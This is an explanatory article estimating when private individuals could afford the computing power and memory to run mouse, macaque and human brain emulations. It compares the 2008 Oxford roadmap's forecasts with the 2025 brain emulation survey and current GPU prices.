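# When could private individuals afford to run animal and human brain emulations?

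## What does it mean to run a brain emulation at home?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces what happens inside it. It has a counterpart for each neuron, or nerve cell, and each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. To make one, researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, image the slices in enough detail to trace the wiring, and turn the tracing into equations that a computer can solve step by step. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how this might work and what it would require.

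A finished brain emulation is a file. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts the working data of a mouse brain at 1 to 2 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 3 to 5 petabytes for a human brain, which would fill a couple of hundred large hard disks. Copying either file would cost little compared with making it, so the price of the hardware that runs it helps determine whether emulations stay with a few laboratories, companies and governments or spread to many private owners.

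People have different reasons for asking when private individuals could afford brain emulations. Neuroscientists want emulations to run experiments on. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of "copyable brains" could be immense, and they raised the prospect of back-up copies of a person. Others worry that an emulated animal or human might be able to suffer, and that copies on private machines would be hard to count or protect.

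### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A laptop emulates an old games console when it imitates the console's low-level operations closely enough for the original games to run. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains. They distinguish an emulation, which mimics the brain's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description, from a simulation, which mimics outward results.

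They also defined simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be a brain's state at time t, and let I be its incoming signals. The brain's next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)), for some rules f and g. A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

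The definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a weaker test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passed would do something the original brain might have done, though not exactly what it went on to do.

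Zanichelli and colleagues use the same distinction and illustrate it with a large language model, an AI system that generates text, trained on somebody's diary. The system might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none. Everyday usage is looser. Max Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, that language models are brain simulators "in a sense" (*How far are we from a human brain simulation*), but wrote in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are not.

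A definition that leaves the level of description open needs a floor, or almost any network of artificial neurons could pass. In the web edition of the survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set one under the name "minimal brain emulation". The model must:

- cover approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- follow an accurate connectome, meaning a wiring diagram that goes down to individual synapses;
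- include the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit with no shape;
- operate on the timescale of neuronal spiking, which means milliseconds.

"Whole brain" here means at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. In the PDF edition, the neuron threshold is 90%.

A model could meet all of these conditions and still be a poor likeness, according to the survey. The list also leaves out plasticity, the change in synapses through which brains learn. In the essay, Schons also requires plasticity, certain cells other than neurons, and modulating systems such as hormones. A model with frozen synapses is cheaper to run, but it cannot form new memories, and the post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that its behaviour would stay plausible for only seconds or minutes.

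Nobody has emulated a mammal, even by the lower standard. The largest detailed mouse model that the Allen Institute (2025) describes ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. It covered the cortex, with almost ten million neurons, or about a seventh of the animal's total. Its builders had no mouse connectome on which to base the wiring. For humans, Schons describes a 2024 human-scale simulation from Fudan University in China with all 86 billion neurons. Its builders extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and they cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain.

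Fruit fly emulation is much further along. A 2024 model uses the fly's real wiring and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, agreed with 91% of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming. However, the model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, and it does not learn or fly.

### Spikes, sums and memory

A neuron adds up the signals that reach it and, when its voltage crosses a threshold, fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond. In clinical recordings, human neurons typically average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second. Each spike travels to the neuron's synapses, which are 200 to 800 nanometres wide. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event. Because one neuron may have thousands of synapses, a single spike can cause thousands of these events, and they account for most of the computing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for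 the AI transition* estimates that synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic in the more detailed of the survey's two reference models.

Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs 67 trillion FLOP/s on the kind of arithmetic that brain models need. A person doing one calculation a second would take about two million years to do what the chip does in one second. Schons estimates that simulating a single simple neuron takes only one to ten million operations a second, about as much as a computer uses to drag a small emoji across a PowerPoint slide.

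A fast processor is useful only if it can get the data it needs from memory. Memory capacity is the amount of data that a machine can hold ready for use. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, five times as much as a laptop with 16. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the machine can read and write that data. Brain models need especially high bandwidth because, for each spike, the machine must read data on thousands of synapses but does only a little arithmetic with each. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold. As a result, many chips running a large brain model spend most of their time waiting for data.

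The real-time factor is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity. The Fudan model had a factor of 120 on 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs), so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. At that rate, simulating a sixteen-hour waking day would take eighty days.

### How many neurons and synapses?

Any estimate of the hardware starts with the number of neurons and synapses in the brain. Neuron counts are fairly reliable, because anatomists can dissolve a brain and count the cell nuclei. In 2007, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that the rhesus macaque, the monkey most common in neuroscience, has about 6.4 billion neurons. Synapses are far harder to count, so the table gives ranges for the three mammals.

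| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | Zanichelli and colleagues, web edition |
| Fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 | about 50 million | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | Neurons: Zanichelli and colleagues; synapses: calculated from their figures |
| Macaque | about 6.4 billion | 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹³ | Neurons: Herculano-Houzel and colleagues; synapses: scaled from the human ratio |
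| Human | about 86 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Zanichelli and colleagues; *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* |

The mouse range comes from two ways of estimating the number of synapses. Software detected 523 million synapses in one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. At 500 million per cubic millimetre, a brain of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres would hold a little over 2 × 10¹¹. The Fugaku model has about 2,600 synapses per neuron, which would give a similar total of 1.8 × 10¹¹ for the whole brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues also write that a mammalian neuron forms between 8,000 and 30,000 synapses, which would give between 6 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹² for 70 million neurons.

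The lower result looks more likely because about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells that receive only a few connections each. But the density method extrapolates from one cube of cortex to the entire brain, so a tenfold range fairly reflects current knowledge.

The usual range for the number of synapses in a human brain is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The best single measurement, from 2001, is 164 trillion, plus or minus 17%, but it covers only the neocortex, which contains at most 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The bottom of the usual range is therefore hard to defend. The LessWrong post gives 170 trillion for the whole brain, barely more than the measurement for the neocortex alone. This report has no comparable measurement for the macaque, and its range is based on the assumption that a monkey's neurons have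 as many synapses on average as a human's.

Simulating synapses takes most of the computing, so ten times as many synapses would require nearly ten times as much hardware. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, a tenfold difference in synapse count would shift the date at which someone could afford to run a mouse emulation by nearly seven years. The sixfold range for humans would shift the date for a human emulation by about five years. Disagreement about how much biological detail to include would add to this uncertainty.

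### Paying once and paying by the hour

Making an emulation and running it are separate expenses, paid by different people. The whole field shares part of the cost of making one, because researchers must learn the rules by which neurons respond and synapses change. The *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* post argues that most of this work would need doing only once, since individuals differ mainly in their wiring. Each new brain would still need scanning, tracing and at least some model fitting, which means adjusting the equations until they match recordings. Fitting can take a lot of computing, but the amount varies so much from case to case that Zanichelli and colleagues declined to estimate it and gave figures only for running.

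Creating an emulation is a one-time cost, but running costs recur for every copy, for as long as it runs. The two costs can differ enormously. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, estimates that a mouse emulation project would cost $1 billion or more, whereas Schons estimates that about 20 GPUs could run a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons. Anyone who later receives a copy of the file needs only the GPUs.

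To run an emulation at home, a person needs both affordable hardware and a copy of the emulation file. Whoever paid for the scan might keep the file secret or license it narrowly, and then cheap hardware would change little. A mouse-sized file could leak on a single portable drive, but a file of several petabytes would be much harder to carry off unnoticed.

What people can afford varies, so it is useful to consider several budgets. A gaming PC costs about $3,000 and a workstation about $10,000. A wealthy enthusiast, or a club whose members pool their money, might spend up to $100,000. Someone who rents computing power might spend $1,000 a month, or $36,000 over three years. A rented emulation runs only loosely "at home", because the chips are in a company's data centre and the company has a record of its customer, though not necessarily of what the customer is running.

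None of these buyers needs to run a brain in real time. A machine with a tenth of the necessary speed can run the same brain ten times slower, at a real-time factor of 10. Too little memory is a worse problem, because the processor needs quick access to the state of every synapse, and keeping part of that state on disk slows the machine drastically. In the LessWrong post's estimate for a human brain, memory determines how many chips are needed once the software has cut out unnecessary arithmetic.

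## How much computing did the 2008 roadmap say a brain needs?

In the "Computer requirements" chapter of their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the hardware needed to emulate a human brain. They counted the things the model must track, such as synapses or molecules, and multiplied that count by the arithmetic operations each one needs per time step and by the number of time steps in a second of brain activity. This gives the required speed in FLOP/s. For memory, they multiplied the count by the bytes each one takes up. They then extended past trends in computing per dollar to find the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing to run the model in real time.

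The roadmap's computing estimates depend on the level of detail. It has eleven levels, and six of them show the range. A population model tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons. A spiking network has a point neuron for every cell and a connection for every synapse. An electrophysiology model divides each neuron into connected compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels (pores that let current cross the cell membrane). The metabolome level adds the concentrations of small molecules in every compartment, and the proteome level adds proteins and gene activity. A single-molecule model tracks the position and velocity of every molecule in the brain.

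| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Year for $1 million, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10¹³ connections between groups | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 | 2087 |
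| Proteome | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

The years in the table are for processing. Memory becomes affordable earlier at the finer levels. For a metabolome model, $1 million would buy enough memory in 2029, but on the faster trend it would not buy enough processors until 2044.

Finer models also need shorter time steps. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the order of spikes only a few milliseconds apart, so the spiking network model takes 1,000 steps a second. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the electrophysiology model takes 10,000. A single-molecule model needs 10¹⁵ steps a second.

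### Working the spiking level by hand

The roadmap lists 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the spiking row, but the row's inputs multiply to 10¹⁹ (10¹⁵ connections × 10 operations for each connection × 1,000 steps a second). The other rows above are consistent with their inputs, so this looks like a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the years from the smaller number. Using 10¹⁹ would move 2019 to about 2023 and 2042 to about 2048.

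The error is no larger than the uncertainty in the synapse count. With the low estimate of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses instead of 10¹⁵, the same calculation gives 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, close to the figure printed in the roadmap.

The neurons themselves account for at most an eighth of the printed total. The simplest spiking neuron model takes about 5 operations per millisecond, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a cell's membrane, take about 1,200. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

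The roadmap's appendix lists the size and speed of simulations from the same period, which allow a rough check. In 2007, Frye and colleagues ran 8 million simple spiking neurons with about 50 billion synapses on 4,096 processors of an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. The model included learning and ran ten times slower than real time. That many Blue Gene processors had a combined peak of about 11 trillion FLOP/s, so running the model in real time would have taken about 2,200 FLOP/s per synapse. The roadmap's printed total works out to 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, and the full product to 10,000.

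A 2006 simulation by Djurfeldt and colleagues provides a similar check on the electrophysiology level. It had 11 billion synapses and 22 million neurons, each with six compartments. Simulating one second took 5,942 seconds on a machine rated at 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. Running in real time would therefore have needed about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse, compared with the roadmap's 10 million per compartment. Both checks count the machine's full rated speed, including capacity left unused while processors waited for data. They support the roadmap's arithmetic, but they cannot show that either level is detailed enough to reproduce a brain.

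Most earlier estimates at a similar level of detail were lower. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 1999, and Bostrom himself estimated 10¹⁷ in 1998. One reason the roadmap's number is higher is that its model updates every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, which is close to what programmers call time-driven simulation. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fired once a second on average, 10¹⁵ synapses would receive 10¹⁵ spikes a second, and at 10 operations per spike the model would need only 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

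### From operations to dates

Sandberg and Bostrom turned these requirements into dates using two rates of progress in processing. They fitted a curve to decades of prices for ordinary computers and found that a dollar bought ten times as much processing every 6.4 years. For supercomputers, they used a tenfold increase every 3.7 years. They estimated that memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years.

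There is less evidence for the supercomputer rate. It matches how quickly machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, gained speed from 1993 to 2008. The ranking does not include prices, and the roadmap suggested that supercomputers were improving faster than single processors because builders kept putting more processors into each machine. More processors usually cost more, so the speed of the largest machines can grow faster than the speed a dollar buys.

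The supercomputer dates also seem to start from the wrong price. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom say that Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, cost about $100 million and ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that starting price, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2026. The roadmap gives 2019, which follows only if Roadrunner had cost $1 million. Every date in the supercomputer column is therefore about 7.4 years too early, the time it takes for computing to become a hundred times less expensive. The column for ordinary computers does not have this problem.

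### A mouse, a monkey and $1,000

Sandberg and Bostrom scaled their human estimates down to animals by assuming that hardware requirements grow in proportion to the number of synapses. They assumed that a macaque has 14% as many synapses as a human, a cat 3%, a rat 0.26% and a mouse 0.1%. At the spiking level, a mouse emulation would then need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 8 terabytes of memory, and a macaque emulation 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and about 1,100 terabytes. Scaling by the number of neurons instead would put the macaque at only about 7% of the human requirement, which would make its dates one or two years earlier.

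The level of detail affects the processing needed more than the choice of animal does. An electrophysiological emulation needs 10,000 times as much processing as a spiking network, while a human brain has only 1,000 times as many synapses as a mouse's. By the roadmap's figures, emulating a mouse brain with multi-compartment neurons would therefore take more processing than emulating a human brain with point neurons.

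At the same rates, cutting the budget from $1 million to a private individual's $1,000 delays the dates by 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 years on the trend for ordinary computers. A mouse emulation needs a thousandth of the hardware, so it becomes affordable at $1,000 in the same year as a human emulation at $1 million.

| Brain and level, for $1,000 | Supercomputer trend, as printed | Supercomputer trend, Roadrunner at $100 million | Ordinary computers |
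|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, spiking | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| Macaque, spiking | 2027 | 2034 | 2056 |
| Human, spiking | 2030 | 2037 | 2061 |
| Mouse, electrophysiology | 2033 | 2040 | 2068 |
| Macaque, electrophysiology | 2041 | 2048 | 2082 |
| Human, electrophysiology | 2044 | 2051 | 2087 |

Someone with $10,000 could start 3.7 or 6.4 years earlier than someone with $1,000, depending on the trend, and a club with $100,000 could start 7.4 or 12.8 years earlier. The club could run a human spiking network in about 2030 on the corrected supercomputer trend, or about 2048 on the other trend.

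The supercomputer trend could apply to private buyers too. The roadmap mentions Microwulf, a small "personal supercomputer" from 2007 that cost $48 per billion FLOP/s, about half as much as Roadrunner for the same computing speed. Memory could be a bigger obstacle. A thousandfold improvement at the memory trend's rate adds 14 years, so $1,000 would not buy enough memory for a human spiking network until 2033, three years after the date the roadmap gives for the processing.

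These dates also leave out the computing needed to simulate a body and its surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a complete human body would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and surroundings convincing to every sense several times that. Both are negligible next to the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needed for a human brain. But a mouse brain at the spiking level needs only 10¹⁵, so surroundings of that quality could add a large fraction to the owner's bill. Cruder surroundings would cost much less, and they thought existing game engines were probably adequate for early tests.

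### The forecast against today's prices

In the forecast based on supercomputer trends, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019, or in 2026 with the price corrected. In the forecast based on ordinary computers, it would buy only about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2026 and would not buy 10¹⁸ until 2042.

The result depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For 16-bit numbers, $1 million would buy about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, not counting the cost of servers. If that grew by another 49%, the yearly rate Epoch AI measured, it would reach 1.3 × 10¹⁷ by the end of 2026, about an eighth of the 10¹⁸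 in the forecast.

AI chips reach those speeds in special units that multiply large matrices. These units are poorly suited to scattered updates to individual synapses. Brain models typically use 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI uses a 2025 price of $26,000 per H100, so $1 million buys 38 of them, with a combined 32-bit speed of 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is very close to the forecast for ordinary computers, but 10¹⁸ is nearly 400 times higher.

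*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers, but that the doubling time for 64-bit numbers was between 2.05 and 3.79 years. The Top500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, so the roadmap's faster forecast extended a trend in 64-bit speed, which Nvidia later made a lower priority.

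The slower forecast may have been nearly right partly by luck. In an earlier analysis of graphics chips released from 2006 to 2021, Epoch AI found that FLOP/s per dollar took 8.17 years to grow tenfold, slower than either of the roadmap's rates. But graphics chips started well ahead of the ordinary processors that Sandberg and Bostrom used for their trend. A footnote in the roadmap mentions a debate over whether gaming cards already cost only about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s. An H100 costs about $0.39 per billion at 32 bits, though that price also covers its fast memory and matrix units. Prices can also rise. In 2026, graphics cards became 35% more expensive in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

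The memory forecast was less accurate. It implied that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes in 2019, which works out to 12.5 cents a gigabyte, or $2 for the 16 gigabytes in a laptop. Those 16 gigabytes actually cost tens of dollars. The fast memory attached to processors is even scarcer, and the 38 H100s hold only about 3 terabytes in total. That comparison is harsh, because the roadmap priced ordinary memory, which costs much less per gigabyte. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth on Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, about half as fast as 32-bit speed. A private owner who relied on the roadmap's dates would therefore be more likely to run short of memory than of processing power.

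### Which level would be enough?

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where Sandberg and Bostrom informally asked participants how much detail an emulation would need. Most answers fell between the spiking network and the metabolome. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others suspected that early emulations might need details of protein complexes, although they thought mature ones could mostly omit them. John Fiala, a neuroscientist, argued that a spiking network was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain, and that the metabolome or something finer was probably necessary to reproduce everything its cells compute.

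This was a small poll of people already interested in the subject, and even its consensus leaves a wide range of processing requirements. Emulating a brain at the level of its metabolome takes ten million times as much processing as emulating it as a spiking network. Computers would meet the higher requirement 25 years after the lower one on the supercomputer trend, and 45 years after it on the trend for ordinary computers.

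Sandberg and Bostrom called their estimates "quite debatable" but argued that exact numbers were unnecessary, since a tenfold error would shift a date by only about five years. This holds only if computing prices fall as fast as they assumed. At the rate Epoch AI measured for graphics chips, a tenfold error shifts the date by eight years. A ten-thousandfold error, such as assuming a spiking network is enough when electrophysiology is necessary, shifts it by more than thirty.

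The roadmap also lists biological processes that might add to the load. An emulation might have to include glia, the brain's other main type of cell. That would increase the memory at least tenfold but add much less processing, because glia change over seconds rather than milliseconds. Electrical fields between neurons might matter too. Modelling them would take only about 10 terabytes of memory, but as much processing as a detailed model of every cell. Software shortcuts could reduce the requirements drastically, but the roadmap's estimates don't assume any.

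The 2008 roadmap concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if simulating electrophysiology is enough, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. This conclusion is based on the supercomputer trend, which gives 2033 as printed and about 2040 with the price corrected. The trend for ordinary computers gives 2068. Emulating a human brain at the electrophysiology level needs 10²² FLOP/s, but the roadmap also cites a study's estimate that heat would limit supercomputers to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s with the technology then in sight.

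To account for these uncertainties together, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios using the roadmap's processing requirements. He centred the level of detail on electrophysiology, varied the computing budget from $1 million to $1 billion, and assumed that hardware progress would eventually slow. Among the scenarios where human emulation arrived at all, it arrived by 2064 in half and before 2040 in only 2.4%. He left out memory because he thought it would very likely be sufficient many years before processing, an assumption that looks less safe now.

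In 56% of the model's scenarios, hardware was the last requirement to be met, and the first emulation cost between $1 million and $1 billion to run. In the others, computers kept getting cheaper while scanning or neuroscience caught up, and in some of those $1 million could run thousands of emulations or more as soon as emulation became possible. Sandberg warned that the probabilities largely reflect his own guesses.

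## How have the estimates changed since 2008?

In the summary of their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that emulating a human brain would require about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for a spiking network in the 2008 roadmap were fairly similar, at 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 8 petabytes. Hardware has changed more than the estimated requirements, and memory is now a tighter limit than computing speed.

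### Two models of a brain

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, so Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements of two models as reference points. They describe the first as a simplified lower bound and the second as moderately complex, and they warn that an emulation could require more than either.

The first model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simplest kind of spiking point neuron. Such a neuron behaves like a leaky bucket. Incoming current raises its voltage, which drains back towards a resting level when the input stops. One equation describes this:

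τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + RI

Here u is the voltage, u₀ the resting level, I the incoming current, R the resistance of the cell membrane, and τ a constant that sets how quickly the voltage decays. When u crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. Computing this takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s.

The synapses in this model are equally simple. Each arriving spike produces a current that rises and fades along a curve called an alpha function, and every spike through the same synapse has the same effect. By a rough count, such a synapse takes 4 operations per time step and 8 bytes of memory. At 10,000 steps a second, that is 40,000 FLOP/s, as much computation as a whole neuron takes.

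The second model divides each neuron into five connected compartments and applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each one. In every compartment, the voltage V changes according to

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, through potassium channels and through a constant leak. Each g is the greatest possible conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n track how far the channels' gates have opened, and they change with the voltage. The input I includes current from neighbouring compartments, so activity in one branch of the cell can influence another. A point neuron cannot reproduce this, but real neurons use it, for instance to detect inputs that arrive together on the same branch.

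In the second model, a synapse's strength also depends on its recent spikes. The model uses the Tsodyks–Markram equations, in which each spike uses up some of the synapse's resources, which then recover. Spikes in a rapid burst can therefore have weaker and weaker effects. The equations also allow repeated spikes to strengthen the synapse. Both changes fade within seconds.

The survey's data repository lists this model's compute requirements as 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse, according to the appendix of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The synapse figure comes from 8 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second. Each synapse also takes 16 bytes of memory.

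### Adding up the brain

For a human brain, the arithmetic of the second model is short:

- Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total, because the average neuron has about 2,000 of them and one of these neurons adds only as much to the total as 43 synapses. The table repeats the calculation for a mouse, using the synapse density that Zanichelli and colleagues give, and for a macaque, using the human number of synapses per neuron.

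| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s for neurons | FLOP/s for synapses | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 7 × 10⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 terabytes |
| Macaque | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.2 petabytes |
| Human | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 petabytes |

The human figures agree with the survey's summary of "about 10¹⁹" FLOP/s and "1 to 3 petabytes". Those ranges also cover the simpler model, which would need about half as much of everything (7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 1.4 petabytes).

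The summary gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse, but the table's figures are nearly twice the top of both ranges. The summary's upper figures, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 2 terabytes, each correspond to about 1.2 × 10¹¹ synapses. The survey's synapse density gives about 2.2 × 10¹¹, a count that is at least based on a measurement. A mouse with 10¹² synapses, the top of the plausible range, would need 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 16 terabytes. A human brain with 10¹⁵ synapses would need 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 16 petabytes.

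The second model resembles the roadmap's electrophysiology level, which also used compartments and ion channels, but Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for that level was 10²² FLOP/s, about 700 times higher. They assumed that a human brain has 10¹⁵ compartments, or roughly 10,000 per neuron, while the newer model uses five per neuron. They also assumed 1,000 operations per compartment per step, compared with 69 in the newer model. The estimate fell mainly because the modellers chose to simulate each neuron in less detail, not because anyone found that brains are simpler.

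Zanichelli and colleagues explain the choice by saying that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its body. But they also report that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

### Why memory runs out first

The survey compares its human estimate with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI. Colossus can theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, seven times what the second model needs, but that speed comes from the chips' matrix units, which brain models cannot use well. The ordinary arithmetic units would supply about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or half that at 32 bits. If arithmetic were the only limit, Colossus would run one human brain at almost full speed at 16 bits and about half speed at 32 bits.

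It would run far more slowly in practice, because the chips could not fetch data quickly enough. At every step of a time-driven simulation, the processor reads 16 bytes for each synapse and performs 8 operations. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second, and in the time it takes to read 16 bytes, it could perform over 350 operations. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle about 98% of the time.

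Emulating the whole human brain would require reading 16 bytes for each of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses 10,000 times a second, or 27 million terabytes per second. That would take the combined bandwidth of about 9 million H100s, though 209,000 could do the arithmetic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that clever software could reduce this data traffic and estimates 400,000 to 1 million chips. A tenfold reduction seems possible. Spikes take time to travel between neurons, so a program could fetch a synapse's data once and advance it several steps before moving on. That would still require about 900,000 chips, and the post does not explain how to reach 400,000.

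These problems have grown. In 2004, NEC's Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory and ran at 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. El Capitan, the American machine that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, has 540 times as much memory and is over 42,000 times as fast. Its 5.4 petabytes could hold two copies of the second model of a human brain, but its processors are about eight times too slow to run one copy in real time.

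Links between chips have improved even more slowly than memory bandwidth, by a factor of only 1.4 every two years. An emulation too large for one chip depends on these links, because neurons on one chip send spikes to neurons on many others. In a 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, Cremonesi and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and communication delays were the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron model they studied.

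### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

A time-driven simulation spends most of its work updating synapses that have received no new spike. If a neuron fires once a second and the simulation updates each of its outgoing synapses 10,000 times a second, 9,999 of those updates involve no new spike. An event-driven simulation skips those updates.

A program can wait for a spike before updating a synapse because, between spikes, each of the three variables in the Tsodyks–Markram model drifts exponentially towards its resting value. When a spike arrives, the program can calculate the current values directly from the time since the last one. The appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* counts about 75 operations per spike for the three exponentials and up to 25 for everything else. At one spike a second, a synapse then needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, an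 800-fold reduction. At three spikes a second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

The reduction for the whole brain is much smaller because the neurons in the second model still have to be updated constantly. Their voltages keep changing between spikes, and no simple formula gives the later values directly. For a human brain, the compute for synapses falls from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but the compute for neurons stays at 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the total falls 44-fold.

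By Zanichelli and colleagues' own figures, event-driven simulation of five-compartment neurons would reduce the total computation less than fiftyfold, even if the synapses required none. That is less than the several orders of magnitude they write that it saves. The reduction is larger with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, because they need so little computation. At 100 operations per spike, this simpler model of a human brain would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, over 300 times less than before.

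The choice of neuron model matters more in an event-driven simulation, where the second model takes about sixteen times as much computation as the first. In a time-driven simulation, it takes only about twice as much, because most of the computation goes to synapses.

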